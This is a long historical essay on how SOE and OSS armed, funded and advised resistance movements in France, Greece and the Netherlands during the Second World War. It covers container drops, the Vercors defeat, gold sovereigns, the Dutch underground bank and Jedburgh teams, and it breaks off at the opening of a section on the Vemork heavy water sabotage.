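ARSOF History credits Area H with 3,055 tons of supplies for France in the first nine months of 1944. These are American tons of 2,000 pounds, equal to about 2,728 British tons. Foot's table gives almost the same figure, 2,731 tons, for American aircraft from Britain in those months. Slightly more than half of what Area H packed went to the RAF, so its total would not be expected to match the American figure this closely. The 3,055 tons may instead be what American aircraft dropped, whoever had packed it.

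A night drop delivered at most 15 to 20 containers to a single ground, according to Résistance Française's *Operation Cadillac le parachutage* (2015), which was too few once calls for arms were coming from the whole country. In February 1944 the Air Ministry rejected daylight drops because it expected German fighters to shoot down too many aircraft. That month the Germans collected an unusually large share of the 220 containers dropped through cloud in Haute-Savoie. By the summer the Allies controlled the air over France. On 25 June 180 American B-17s with fighter escorts dropped 2,160 containers according to Malcher's *Operation Cadillac 14 July 1944*, or 2,077 according to Foot. On 14 July 349 bombers, escorted by 534 fighters, dropped nearly 3,800. Together with operations on 1 August and 9 September, these four days of daylight drops delivered about 8,900 containers, or 44 per cent of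 everything that American aircraft from Britain dropped to France.

The long wait had one advantage, because arms that came too early tended to end up with the Germans. PROSPER, F section's big circuit around Paris, received 254 containers up to June 1943 and another 190 in ten days of that month. Soon afterwards the Germans imprisoned most of its leaders and seized many of its dumps. William Mackenzie, who wrote SOE's secret in-house history, judged that the stocks of early 1943 were too big to survive intact until the landings of June 1944. If the French resistance had received Gubbins's 7,875 containers in 1942, it might not have had many of them left by D-Day.

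### What filled the maquis

The first maquisards were mostly hiding from the labour draft. Fritz Sauckel, who was rounding up workers for German factories, insisted that Vichy conscript young Frenchmen, and a law of 16 February 1943 set up the Compulsory Labour Service. Many of those who refused to go stayed with friends or relations. Chemins de mémoire estimates that at least one in ten agreed to join the maquis. In March the leaders of the main resistance movements in the south asked London for money and equipment, because they suddenly had men who needed false papers, food, shelter and some training. Aircraft dropped 170 containers on all of France that quarter. Britain did not make the maquis a priority, and they were short of weapons until the spring of 1944.

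| Date | Estimated men in the maquis | Containers dropped from Britain so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1942 | Very few | 210 |
| Autumn 1943 | 18,000 to 32,000 | 4,307 (end of September) |
| Spring 1944 | About 50,000 | 12,224 (end of March) |
| Summer 1944 | Hundreds of thousands of newcomers | 73,918 (end of September) |

Many of the 4,307 containers dropped by September 1943 went to circuits in northern and western France, far from the hills where most maquisards lived. The maquis seem to have kept growing that winter even though deliveries halved, which suggests that the prospect of getting a gun was not the main attraction. The comparison is shaky because the autumn and spring estimates come from different people, who may not have counted the same bands. But many of the bands in central and southern France were so small and secret that neither SOE nor de Gaulle's service ever made contact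 with them. Their members wanted only to stay out of Germany, and they did so without receiving any containers.

Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, claimed after the war that southern France had been in "a general revolt" from January 1944. He wrote this to help his defence in a war crimes trial, so he had good reason to make the resisters sound dangerous. Still, he dated the revolt to the end of a quarter in which France had received 139 tons of stores.

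Labour conscription probably explains when men joined the maquis better than why. A man who only wanted to avoid the draft could hide in a cousin's barn, as many did. Chemins de mémoire attributes the decision to join mostly to patriotism. But the labour law meant that a patriotic young man could no longer wait at home for the Allies.

The surge of the summer of 1944 is harder to interpret, because the landing in Normandy raised the figures in both columns of the table. The Allies sent more aircraft because their armies fighting in France could use the help, and more French people joined the maquis because liberation had begun. SOE had prepared to call out the resistance province by province, but on the night of 5 June Eisenhower's headquarters had the BBC send the action messages to the whole country at once. Foot writes that the resistance "called itself out over much of the country". The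 number of maquisards would have jumped that month even if no more containers had come, though a much larger proportion of them would have been unarmed.

Drops also went where resistance groups already existed. An aircraft needed a reception committee, so places without a group got nothing, and the biggest and best-connected groups got the most. The locations of the drops and the maquis would therefore have largely matched even if parachuted arms had attracted no recruits.

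The best contemporary evidence that arms attracted recruits comes from a memorandum of February 1944 by Claude Dansey of SIS, who wanted SOE's flights cut. Dansey reported that André Dewavrin, de Gaulle's intelligence chief, doubted that even 2,000 men could be found anywhere in France to act together in a guerrilla offensive. But according to Dansey, Dewavrin also thought that a group of under a thousand might suddenly grow to more than 10,000, given arms and an opportunity. Dewavrin later pointed out that he had been in Algiers until the end of that month, though he did not dispute the views attributed to him.

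SOE, too, treated the supply of arms as a limit on numbers. It told its mission to the Vercors, a plateau near Grenoble, to urge local leaders not to take in more men than they could arm adequately. The maquis depended on airdrops for its size only in the number of men who could fight, since the labour draft and the approach of liberation brought in recruits faster than the aircraft could arm them. Communist bands, which had little besides pistols, complained loudly about their share.

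### Glières and the Vercors

The two best-known maquis of 1944, at Glières in Haute-Savoie and in the Vercors, each occupied a plateau in the Alps. Both received airdropped arms but were defeated. According to Vercors Résistance's *The context of resistance*, Glières had about 500 men and the Vercors more than 2,000, and Allied drops only partly armed the large maquis.

On 6 February 1944 Maurice Schumann, de Gaulle's spokesman on the BBC, ordered waiting members of the Secret Army to join the maquis. The first 54 containers of arms landed on the Glières plateau eight days later, on 14 February. If they were Load A, they held about 333 firearms (27 Brens, 162 rifles, 121 Stens and a couple of dozen pistols), enough for two men in three. The leaders hoped to tie down German troops far from the landing beaches. They also wanted to show that the French army, humiliated in 1940 and again in 1942,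 could still fight, so they had to stay on the plateau and be seen there. German troops overran it in late March. Weapons and Warfare concludes that more drops did not in themselves bring more military success.

The Vercors had much more time and, in the end, far more weapons. The plateau is about thirty miles long and twelve wide, walled in by cliffs, with farmland, a large forest and some 5,000 inhabitants. When an Allied mission visited early in 1944, it found about 3,000 maquisards, 500 of them lightly armed. H. Thackthwaite, the British officer in charge, reported in May that some of the men knew how to use heavy weapons. He asked for Vickers machine-guns, mortars and PIATs (hand-held anti-tank weapons), and added: "No Stens, they have enough already." Francis Cammaerts, F section's organiser in the region, had sent much the same advice in April.

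SOE did not follow it. The next mission, which parachuted in at the end of June, had orders to arm the 2,500 less active maquisards with Stens, rifles and grenades. Heavy machine-guns and possibly mortars might come later. The orders added that true guerrilla tactics did not call for heavy weapons and that the maquis should avoid open fighting. This advice suited a band that planned to ambush convoys and run away, but the men on the plateau were already preparing to defend it. French regular officers in London and Algiers favoured a plan under which large maquis would seize strong positions and defy the Germans to retake them, and a French general in Algiers had signed an order for the Vercors to come out into open resistance on D-Day. He did not say whether he meant the landing in Normandy or the later one on the Mediterranean coast, and he apparently told nobody at SOE's base in Algiers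 about the order.

On 14 July American bombers dropped about a thousand containers on the Vercors plateau, with Stens, ammunition and clothes but no heavy weapons. A thousand containers of Load A would have held over 6,000 firearms, nearly two for each of the 3,200 men whom the commander, Colonel Huet, had called up by then. The true number was lower because some containers held clothing, but the Vercors was no longer short of light arms. German fighters and artillery were attacking the dropping ground within minutes.

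Four days later some 10,000 German troops attacked with air support. The defenders held them at the cliff tops until 21 July, when about twenty German gliders carrying just over two hundred men landed on an airstrip that the maquis had been laying out for Allied transport aircraft. Huet used up his whole reserve trying to dislodge them and failed. On 23 July he gave the order to disperse, which Foot thinks he should have given five days earlier. The Germans burned the villages and tortured and killed everyone they could catch.

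Mortars might well have driven two hundred men off an airstrip, but they are much less likely to have saved the Vercors plateau. *Freeing France* (Jones, 2008) counts 60 German combat divisions in France that year, and the Germans could have brought up more troops than the Vercors could have resisted with supplies from the air. Heavy weapons also use up heavy ammunition, which would have had to come by parachute too. Although London could be blamed for sending the wrong weapons for a siege, French officers had chosen to fight that way.

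Elsewhere, the same kinds of light weapons worked well for bands that did not try to hold ground. In August an Allied officer watched an ambush in the Creuse, in central France. A German column of armoured cars, lorries and a few tanks was already moving at only about five miles an hour, stopping for felled trees and suspected traps. A section of the maquis with about six rifles and two Brens, roughly a fifth of the rifles and Brens in one Load A, fired into it for under five minutes, then withdrew. The officer thought 30 to 40 men had been hit, though he admitted that such numbers are hard to judge. The whole column stopped to shell the woods and kept firing long after the attackers had gone. Later that month the German 157th Division, trying to reach Italy through the Alps not far from the Vercors, took three days to cover forty miles, as a company of cyclists dismounted to search every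 likely ambush spot.

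## Money from outside and money raised at home

A maquisard needed food every day but ammunition only when he fought. His family lost his wages when he left home and might need support for years if the Germans caught him. Resistance groups also paid for forged papers, train fares, petrol, rent and bribes. Much of the money went to people who did not fight. Joods Monument's *Nationaal Steun Fonds* lists people in hiding and the widows of resistance fighters among those supported by the National Support Fund, an underground Dutch bank.

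A hypothetical monthly budget for a maquis of 100 men, based on invented prices, gives a rough total to compare with what London sent.

| Item | Calculation | Francs |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 100 men × 40 francs × 30 days | 120,000 |
| Boots, clothing and tobacco | 100 men × 200 francs | 20,000 |
| Families of arrested men | 10 families × 2,000 francs | 20,000 |
| Petrol and couriers' fares | Lump sum | 15,000 |
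| False papers and medical care | Lump sum | 15,000 |
| Bribes | Lump sum | 10,000 |
| Total | | 200,000 |

This comes to 2,000 francs a man, none of it for weapons. At about 200 francs to the pound, the rate Foot's figures imply, the whole band costs £1,000 a month.

From November 1943 to July 1944, RF section parachuted 1,346,315,000 francs to its agents from English airfields, or about 150 million a month. For the 50,000 or so maquisards of spring 1944, that would be about 3,000 francs each a month, one and a half times the amount in the invented budget. The maquis cannot have received all of it, because RF section's agents also had to fund underground organisations in the towns, and by July there were many more maquisards. Still, London was sending enough cash to feed a large part of the maquis, though it had sent nowhere near enough ammunition. A three-man Jedburgh team brought another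 200,000 francs (50,000 for each member and an extra 50,000 for the leader), which would have kept the invented band for a month.

### Francs from London

One of F section's staff drew up its accounts at the end of the war, with some care. In millions of francs, its agents received:

| Year | Flown in | Borrowed in France | Sent through SOE's escape section | Borrowed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
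| 1941 | 10.0 | 0.06 | None | 0.5% |
| 1942 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 1943 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 6.7 | 40% |
| 1944 | 241.3 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 9% |
| Total | 316.9 | 62.6 | 21.8 | 16% |

The lenders were friendly businessmen. A lender who doubted that an organiser was in touch with London could choose a phrase for the BBC to broadcast as proof.

F section seems to have borrowed so much in 1943 to make up for missed or delayed drops. An organiser who had to pay people the following week could not wait for the next moon, or risk the aircraft failing to find his field, but a local manufacturer could lend him cash at once. Borrowing fell in 1944, when there were far more flights, even though there were also far more people to pay. The money itself took up hardly any room in an aircraft. Even RF section's 1,346 million francs, if all in thousand-franc notes, would have come to about 1.3 million notes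 weighing between one and three tons, against more than 10,000 tons of stores dropped on France during the war.

De Gaulle's side handled much larger sums. Jean Moulin, his delegate in France, spent nearly 70 million francs on dozens of resistance groups between mid-December 1942 and the end of May 1943, according to figures Dewavrin published. F section's agents received only about 79 million in all of 1943. RF section's later deliveries came to about twelve times Moulin's monthly spending. SOE's base in Algiers sent another 70.65 million francs by air between November 1943 and July 1944, and lost 8.5 million more when an aircraft was wrecked.

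RF section's own history claims that none of the money from England was lost in the end. The section's London office did mislay 25 million francs for some weeks, but found them under a sack of secret waste that was due to be incinerated.

Most of the money went to movements likely to side with de Gaulle, so it could influence politics as well as feed people. Foot dismisses the theory that the British or American Treasury printed francs to pay for Gaullism, and says that all of SOE's French currency was genuine. But he saw none of the files of SOE's financial directorate. Officials told him there were constitutional reasons for withholding papers on secret service spending, so he relied on the country sections' histories and glimpses of financial policy in other files. These sources record what left London much better than what happened to it in France. They also omit whatever French groups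 raised without SOE, so London's share of the total is unknown.

Governments in exile supplied some of the sponsors' money. The Polish government in London paid for the separate SOE section that worked with Poles in France. Foot calls the costs comparatively light but gives no figure.

### Gold sovereigns in Greece

Banknotes were much less useful in Greece, where prices rose so fast that paper money might lose most of its value before anyone could spend it. In *The Greek Hyperinflation and Stabilization of 1943–1946*, Makinen (2009) blames the puppet government for relying too heavily on an inflation tax, meaning that it printed money to pay its bills and so reduced the value of the notes everyone else held. Inflation peaked in November 1944, just after liberation.

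The British used gold sovereigns instead. These coins had a face value of one pound, but at the start of the war the Bank of England was paying nearly two pounds for them (39 shillings and threepence). *Gold*, a chapter of the Bank's own wartime history, records that from May 1941 the military drew sovereigns from the Reserve Bank of India for secret service purposes. The gold held in Cairo for the British Minister of State was continually drawn down in the last three years of the war. The Bank had such trouble finding enough coins that it persuaded the Egyptian government to exchange a million sovereigns for gold bars.

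Gold was also worth more than its official price. From June 1943 the British sold gold in the Middle East to slow inflation there, and the Americans soon joined them. They got local currency worth about £18 an ounce on average, while the Bank's official price was £8.40. An agent paying in gold in those markets would have got more than twice its official value. The price in Greece may have been quite different, but a guerrilla leader there had even better reasons to prefer gold to paper money.

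In the autumn of 1942 SOE parachuted a party under Colonel Eddie Myers into Greece, where it helped guerrillas blow up the Gorgopotamos viaduct that November and then stayed on. According to ellinikosemfilios (2011), a Greek history blog, the mission controlled the distribution of money, arms and other supplies, which may have given it leverage over rival bands. NZETC, an online collection that includes New Zealand's war histories, describes the guerrillas Myers found as few and hardly armed. By the end of 1943 the communist-led ELAS had an estimated 20,000 men and its rival EDES had 5,000. Both groups grew while British money was coming in, but NZETC also stresses how much the Greeks hated the occupation, and recruits might have come without the money.

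The figures for sovereigns in Greece are poor. *Greek Inflation*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, cites a British military spokesman who said in November 1944 that the Germans had brought in 1,500,000 to ruin Greek finances and that another 500,000 were thought to be circulating. *Inflation in Greece*, a reader's letter in the same archive, instead cites a Colonel Hill's claim that hundreds of thousands had been taken in to undermine the German currency. The spokesman had an obvious reason to blame the Germans, the letter is second-hand, and neither source gives a usable total for SOE.

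Hundreds of thousands of coins for the guerrillas would not be an absurd total. If each of the 25,000 men of late 1943 had cost one sovereign a month, which is only an assumption, they would have used up 300,000 in a year. In November 1944 Prime Minister Papandreou promised a gold pound to every demobilised guerrilla, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Food for Greece* (1944). The new Greek government also asked the British Treasury for 450,000 sovereigns in exchange for Greek gold held in South Africa.

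Historians of the Balkans now have some financial papers of the kind Foot lacked for France. History Commons describes an open file of correspondence from 1942 to 1944 on SOE's operations there. The file covers the source of the money for guerrillas in Greece, Yugoslavia and Albania, a contingency reserve of sovereigns in Greece, and rewards for Greeks who had helped SOE. The Bank of England's archive also has papers on supplying foreign banknotes to government departments and on the Bank's contacts with SOE and SIS.

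### The Dutch National Support Fund

A group that received nothing from abroad could ask its neighbours for gifts, impose a levy on them, or rob a bank or tax office. A levy could easily lose the group the goodwill it needed. Foot reckons that subversion became difficult or highly dangerous wherever fewer than nineteen in twenty people wholeheartedly favoured the Allies, and a farmer forced at gunpoint to hand over a month's income might soon waver in that support. Robbing a bank or tax office took no money directly from the neighbours, but it required weapons and was bound to attract the police.

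The Dutch resistance took a great deal of money from a bank without using weapons. Walraven van Hall, a broker from Zaandam, near Amsterdam, had already worked for an illegal fund that supported the families of seamen who were away from home when war broke out. In 1942 he and I. J. van den Bosch started the National Support Fund. Yad Vashem's *Hall van Walraven*, an entry in its records of people who rescued Jews, estimates that the fund supported about 8,000 Jews in the second half of the war. The fund also paid for many other resistance activities, according to TracesOfWar's *Walraven van Hall*.

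At first most of the money came from gifts, but the fund soon had to borrow as well. Van Hall's brother Gijs helped him set up what was in effect an underground bank, which collected the money, distributed it and kept accounts. A lender might receive an old, worthless share certificate, which would look ordinary if the police found it and which he could exchange for his money after the war. The brothers also arranged large loans from several banks, which the Dutch government in London guaranteed.

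In 1944 the van Halls defrauded the Dutch central bank without the knowledge of its president, Rost van Tonningen, a prominent Dutch Nazi. The bank held treasury bills, which are the state's written promises to pay a stated sum on a stated date. According to TracesOfWar's *Bank Robbery Oude Turfmarkt 127*, the van Halls had copies forged, exchanged these for the genuine bills and cashed the genuine ones. The resistance gained more than 50 million guilders.

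The fund's total is less certain. *Walraven van Hall*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives 106 million guilders, or about 500 million euros in 2016 money. If that is right, the central bank unwittingly provided about half. City Economist (2015) quotes the Dutch historian Loe de Jong, who put the fund's total expenses at perhaps 500 million dollars in 1988 values, and converts this to more than a billion dollars in 2016. The second estimate is about twice the first. Somebody may have copied the 500 million and changed the currency and the year, or the estimates may cover different things or adjust for inflation differently.

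De Jong was confident that the fund could account for all its expenses at liberation, that nobody had embezzled anything, and that the government repaid all the lenders. That is remarkable for an illegal organisation with about 2,000 people handing out cash. Diplomat Magazine's *Financing the resistance* (2018) reports that the Germans arrested and killed 82 of them, or about one in 25. Van den Bosch was among those killed. The Germans arrested Walraven van Hall in Amsterdam in January 1945 and shot him in Haarlem.

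### Is a guaranteed loan self-financing?

The guilders were already in the Netherlands, so the fund did not need an aircraft to fly them in. The government in exile promised to repay the money, and that promise could fit on a piece of microfilm. The Dutch Resistance Museum has one such film, on which London gives van Hall permission for a loan, according to tmatic.travel's *Oude Turfmarkt 127*.

But the promise would have been worthless if Germany had won, and it was only later in the war that an Allied victory looked likely. The Dutch-Paris Blog, which follows the history of an escape line of that name, explains why the line's organisers had no trouble finding lenders in 1944. A rich man could lend money in a wartime currency that was losing its value and be repaid after the war in a sounder one. Under some schemes he lent French francs and would receive Swiss francs in a Swiss bank account,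 which was ideal if he was thinking of fleeing to Switzerland himself. Patriotism no doubt helped, but the terms were attractive even without it. In 1942 an Allied victory was much less likely, so lenders then may not have responded to a guarantee in the same way.

It also matters who repaid the loans. When F section borrowed from a French manufacturer on London's word, the British were still paying for French resistance, only later than if they had dropped banknotes. The Dutch government repaid van Hall's lenders, so in that sense the National Support Fund was financed by the Dutch themselves, although it relied on a guarantor outside the country. Without the guarantee, the fund could still have collected gifts, as it did at the start, and might have robbed the central bank, but it would probably have been smaller.

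A Dutch builder in Antwerp lent the Dutch-Paris line 2,000,000 Belgian francs against a microfilmed promise of repayment signed by the Dutch ambassador to Switzerland. In February 1946 the Dutch ambassador to Belgium gave him a cheque for the full amount. The next month, the Dutch-Paris Blog reports, he wrote to the Dutch consul in Antwerp that during the war he had also given three and a half million francs to Dutch people in distress, without a guarantee, receipts or a list of names.

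## Jedburgh teams and OSS Operational Groups in France

Aircraft could drop francs and Bren guns to any group that could mark a field with lights, but someone still had to teach people to fire the guns and decide which rival bands should have them. In the summer of 1944 SOE and OSS sent uniformed soldiers into France to help. A Jedburgh team was three men who armed, trained and coordinated existing resistance groups, while an Operational Group was a larger American unit sent to fight.

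### Two kinds of unit

A Jedburgh team had a radio operator and two officers, one of them from the country where the team would land. Under a directive of December 1943, quoted in *Jedburgh Operations* (Nichols, 1993), the team was to bring resistance groups instructions from the Supreme Commander, a radio link, supplies "and, if necessary, leadership".

*Jedburgh Team Operations in Support of the 12th Army Group, August 1944* (Lewis, 1991) reports that 93 teams went to France and another six to the Netherlands. Fifteen teams sailed for North Africa in May 1944, to parachute into southern France from Algiers. The others trained and waited at Milton Hall, a country house near Peterborough. Thirteen teams had reached France by the end of June and 25 by the end of July, so nearly three-quarters of the 93 arrived in August or September.

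Lewis studied eleven teams that dropped in August ahead of the American 12th Army Group, which was driving east across northern France. Six of their 33 men died and at least seven others were wounded. Losses may have been lighter elsewhere, because he considers eastern France one of the harder places to work. Retreating German soldiers shot and killed all three men of Team Augustus on the night of 30 August, after stopping the team's horse-drawn cart in a village near Laon and finding weapons and a radio.

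According to Shaver's *Office of the Strategic Services* (1993), Operational Groups at first had four officers and 30 men. In June 1944 OSS cut them to two officers and 15 men, partly because aircraft space was limited and partly because recruits were scarce. Recruiters wanted strong men who spoke the local language, and only one in ten of those they interviewed volunteered. OSS sent 14 of these sections to France from Algiers between 8 June and 2 September, and eight from England between 31 July and 9 September. At the reduced strength, the 22 sections would have had 374 men, compared with 279 in the 93 Jedburgh teams.

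OSS wanted the Operational Groups to ambush German columns, destroy supplies and cut communications. Those from England also had to stop the retreating Germans from wrecking two hydroelectric plants. Shaver studied six groups closely and concluded that the idea was sound but commanders did not make the most of it. He blamed poor orders, intelligence and air delivery, among other things. Still, seventeen trained soldiers could carry out a raid even where the local maquis was weak, whereas three Jedburghs could do very little without local people to work with.

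### How a team worked

A team's first task was to make contact with the resistance. London normally arranged for a local group to meet the aircraft, but some groups had never met one before. The group that met Teams Benjamin and Bernard on the night of 20 August had chosen a tiny field in the Argonne forest, in north-eastern France. Five of the six Jedburghs landed in trees, and the fifteen men on the ground needed two days and three nights to collect the containers.

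The officers then had to judge the local leaders and find out how many followers each really had. On 26 August Lieutenant Jean-Marie Herenguel of Team Alfred met the resistance commander for the Oise, north of Paris. His team told London that the area had five or six thousand partisans, badly organised but very keen. About 400 of them had arms, around Compiègne and Clermont.

The teams then asked for weapons. London warned most of the northern teams that a drop would take eight days, because groups all over France were requesting supplies and there were not enough aircraft. Alfred's men waited at their field on the night of 26 August, but nothing came. They tried again soon afterwards and stayed until a thunderstorm broke at half past two in the morning. They later learned that the load had landed about fifteen kilometres away and that a communist group had collected it.

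Training could start before the arms arrived. Captain Godfrey Marchant of Team Aubrey obtained Spanish identity papers and travelled round the northern suburbs of Paris every day, teaching sabotage to small groups that included some policemen.

Teams also passed on Allied orders, but could not always enforce them, even when a resistance group had Allied officers, Allied weapons and a radio link to London. Aubrey worked with René Dumont-Guillemet, who ran the SPIRITUALIST circuit east of Paris. On 25 August Dumont-Guillemet told his followers to rise. Within hours London radioed that he must wait for its permission, but he and Marchant decided that calling off the revolt would only cause confusion. On 27 August about twenty vehicles brought volunteers from Paris to lay an ambush on a sunken road near Rougemont. German armour opened fire while they were still unloading. Only two of their Brens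 worked, and nobody but the Jedburghs knew how to fire the four PIATs. Marchant estimated that 86 resisters died, and the team's French officer was also killed. American troops reached the area on 29 August.

### Archibald on the Moselle and Jacob in the Vosges

Major Arthur Denning, Captain François Coste and Sergeant Roger Pierre (a Briton, a Frenchman and an American) formed Team Archibald while in hospital during training. They parachuted in near Nancy in the early hours of 26 August. Their briefing relied on six-month-old information, and nobody had told them they were carrying a large sum of money for the regional resistance leader, known as Planète, who later collected 35 million francs from them. Two reception committees of sixty men each met the team, and both wanted the weapons. Denning gave half to each and joined a maquis led by a Captain Noel in the nearby forest. This group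 already had some arms.

The drop had destroyed the team's radio and damaged many of the weapons. Another Allied agent in the area told London that the team had landed, and a new radio came with the first supply drop. More drops followed, and the band soon had 300 armed men and 250 unarmed. Early in September Denning's men captured a bridge over the Moselle at Charmes. But the American Third Army had run out of petrol and could not reach it, so the Germans retook the town and blew up the bridge. Denning later led four companies of maquisards across the river to support the Americans. He kept asking for arms after 3 September, without success.

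Team Jacob landed farther east, in the Vosges mountains, on 13 August. Its members, Captain Victor Gough, Captain Maurice Boissarie and Sergeant Ken Seymour, found 800 volunteers, of whom only 50 had arms. About 600 had to wait at home. Seymour, the radio operator, had hurt his ankle in the jump, and the Germans captured him on 17 August. The team could still send messages through a party from the Special Air Service (SAS), a British raiding regiment. On 26 August the team asked London for a large supply drop and reported that its own radio was not working.

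Around the beginning of September London tried to drop arms, but the Germans attacked the reception committee and killed or wounded many of its members. Boissarie apparently died in a fight at a farm on 4 September. On 6 September the team cancelled another drop because Germans were on the field. By the middle of the month Gough was working alone. He reported that 100 maquisards had died in a recent battle and that the Germans had captured another 100. He had rallied 200 men and armed them with help from the SAS. London had dropped him a new radio, but it broke on the way down.

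On 18 September Gough radioed that he had contacted 800 maquisards under another leader. He had asked again for arms, and he still had no money. "Great difficulty working alone," he added. The Germans captured him within days. London kept sending him messages until 28 September. The Germans executed him on 25 November.

Both teams lost their radios early and found many more volunteers than guns. Team Archibald soon got a working set, and the Third Army arrived nine days after the team did. Gough held out for five weeks, but no Allied army reached him. With a good radio and more aircraft, he might have armed several hundred more men. But the Germans had already found at least one of his dropping grounds, and more flights would have exposed more people to attack while they waited in fields for the drops.

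### What three men could add to a container

The clearest gain was training. A PIAT was of no use to people who had never fired one, and few maquisards could have learned from a leaflet during a battle. But training took time, and the Jedburghs at Rougemont had met the volunteers from Paris only that morning.

A team was also meant to give a resistance group a direct link to headquarters. Five of the eleven northern teams lost the use of their radio during the drop or within a fortnight, because the set broke or the crystals went missing. London was also receiving so many messages that Lewis thinks the staff could no longer analyse and act on them all. On 11 September Team Stanley, on the Langres plateau in eastern France, asked for an air attack on Germans dug in around a cemetery. Four American fighters arrived three hours later and did considerable damage. The team never found out whether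 London had sent them or they happened to be passing, but its standing with the maquis improved.

When the link worked, people could get what they had asked for. ARSOF History quotes Captain Arthur Frizzell, who commanded Operational Group Emily. He recalled that the containers from Algiers seemed to have been packed especially for his men. They held the items he had requested, along with censored letters from home and, once, a bottle of bourbon. By contrast, the defenders of the Vercors asked for mortars and received Stens and clothes.

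Bad communications also wasted the efforts of resisters who already had arms. An American officer with the 4th Armored Division in Brittany praised those who guarded supply lines and rounded up stragglers. But he thought the Allies had used the resistance at only "50 percent efficiency", because he could not contact groups in the field and London's orders were unclear and late. His figure is an impression, but he saw these problems firsthand.

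The teams' authority is harder to assess. Denning could divide a load between two committees because he belonged to neither. In the Argonne, Teams Benjamin and Bernard started to arrange cooperation with the local communists, but the next day a communist patrol walked into the Jedburghs' abandoned camp, found German troops there and lost ten men. A uniform could also influence the enemy, as the Germans near Team Stanley were willing to surrender to the American army but not to French resisters.

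Resisters could also be effective when the Allied team near them was not. Team Andrew, in the Ardennes, joined CITRONELLE, an earlier Allied mission. After a fight with a German company on 26 August, the two parties hid in the forest for about a week with little ammunition. When the American V Corps arrived, its liaison staff found both missions "quite inactive" but reported that local resisters were doing "a marvelous job". One group of almost 500 armed men was clearing out pockets of Germans under the corps's direction. Lewis thinks the staff underestimated how dangerous the area had been. The resisters also had an army beside them by then, but they do not seem to have needed a Jedburgh team to organise them.

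Lewis judges that the eleven teams were "only marginally successful" behind enemy lines. He gives them more credit for intelligence, for guides who met the advancing armies and for the encouragement people felt at seeing Allied uniforms, though he admits nobody can measure these contributions.

### Did headquarters send them too late?

Many Jedburghs thought they could have done much more if they had arrived earlier. EUCMH's *Jedburgh Team Jacob, August 12 1944*, an online copy of Lewis's case histories, includes several of their complaints.

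| Team | Night of departure | Allied troops arrived after | The team's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and Bernard | 20 August | 9 days | At least two months too late |
| Alfred | 24 August | 8 days | Could have done something useful two weeks earlier |
| Arnold | 24 August | 3 days | Far too late to organise resistance |
| Stanley | 31 August | 13 days | At least a month too late |
| Philip | 31 August | Less than 2 days | Far too late |

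A drop took about eight days to arrange, so teams Arnold and Philip had no realistic chance of getting the arms they requested before the Americans arrived. Team Stanley's weapons came on 9 September, which left it four days to hand them out and teach people to use them.

The planners had always meant most of this work to begin after the landings. SOE tested the idea in March 1943, in an exercise that simulated an Allied breakout from a beachhead. Rosner (1990) explains in *The Jedburghs* that the exercise persuaded SOE and OSS that other agents had to go in first to prepare the local groups. They also decided that the teams should land at least forty miles behind the German lines and that each would need at least 72 hours' notice. The teams therefore became a reserve that headquarters could send wherever a resistance group turned out to need help. Many of the men were on an exercise in Leicestershire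 when they heard that the invasion had started.

Lewis gives further reasons for waiting to send the teams. Teams that arrived a month or two earlier would have armed and trained more people, but would have found it harder to keep those people from rising too soon. The Germans would have had longer to infiltrate the resistance groups and more radio messages to trace. In some areas even a single agent in civilian clothes was in great danger, and three men in uniform would have been easier to spot. Lewis wrote while the headquarters' records were still secret, so these are his own reasons and may not have been the planners'.

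Events in the Ardennes support him. The first members of the CITRONELLE mission landed there in April 1944 and the rest on 5 June. On 12 June a German attack scattered the resistance group they were working with. An American member reported five dead and 140 captured, and guessed that about 100 remained. If Benjamin and Bernard had gone to the neighbouring Argonne two months earlier, as they wished, they would have arrived about a week after that attack.

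Team Frederick's record is the best evidence for the other side. The team landed in Brittany on 9 June and had cut the underground telephone cable between Paris and Brest within a week, according to Nichols. On 7 July it joined local resisters in destroying 20 German lorries. By 20 July the Germans had surrounded the team, which escaped with only its small arms and cipher, and London dropped it another radio. When the BBC called on Brittany to rise in early August, Frederick had been working with the local groups for nearly eight weeks. But Brittany had a well-organised resistance and police who largely sympathised with it, so a team sent just as early to the Ardennes might not have lasted as long.

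The complaint about the last fortnight is therefore stronger than the complaint about the previous two months. London briefed Team Alfred on 9 August, after the Americans had broken out of Normandy, but did not send it until 24 August. None of Lewis's reasons really explains that delay. Leaving on 9 August would have given the team time to receive at least one drop and train some of the people who collected it, provided London could find an aircraft. Team Jacob had more time in the field than any team in the table had before the Allied armies arrived, but it spent most of that time asking for arms and a working radio.

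## Vemork: a sabotage that needed outside training and local knowledge

Eighteen months before Team Jacob was unable to arm most of the 800 volunteers it found in the Vosges, nine men stopped production at Vemork, one of the most important factories in occupied Norway, with explosives they carried in on their backs. The factory was near the town of Rjukan, about 65 miles west of Oslo. All nine men were soldiers whom SOE had trained in Britain, equipped and sent home with orders, although people usually count the attack among the great feats of the Norwegian resistance. "We were sent back to Norway from England as the King's men," Knut Haukelid, one of the nine, says in Hydro's *1943*, an account by the company that owned the plant. He thought the people of Rjukan who helped them were worse off, because they had families and farms and could not disappear into the mountains.

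### What heavy water was for

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. These can split other nuclei and keep a chain reaction going, but in natural uranium they do so only if something slows them down first. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, absorbs very few. A reactor that runs on natural uranium and heavy water also turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

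All water contains a trace of heavy water. An electric current breaks up ordinary water slightly more easily, so the water left behind becomes richer in the heavy kind. According to Waltham's *An Early History of Heavy Water* (1998), producing one litre enriched to 10 per cent took 2,700 litres of natural water and 320 megawatt-hours of electricity. Norsk Hydro was already splitting water on a huge scale at Vemork to make fertiliser, and no other plant in Europe produced heavy water in quantity. After the Germans invaded Norway in 1940, they raised output from 20 litres a year to about a ton. Their physicists estimated that a reactor would need four to five tons.

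Very pure graphite would also have worked. *Piles of piles* (2020) blames Germany's reliance on Norway on an error by the physicist Walther Bothe, who tested graphite in January 1941. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) defends him, arguing that the graphite Germany could make was impractical. According to Waltham, the Germans suspected impurities and worked out how to remove them, but the army refused to pay for trials. The German reactor programme therefore relied on one factory in an occupied country, and the final stage of production took place in 18 cells in the factory's basement.

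### From Grouse to Gunnerside

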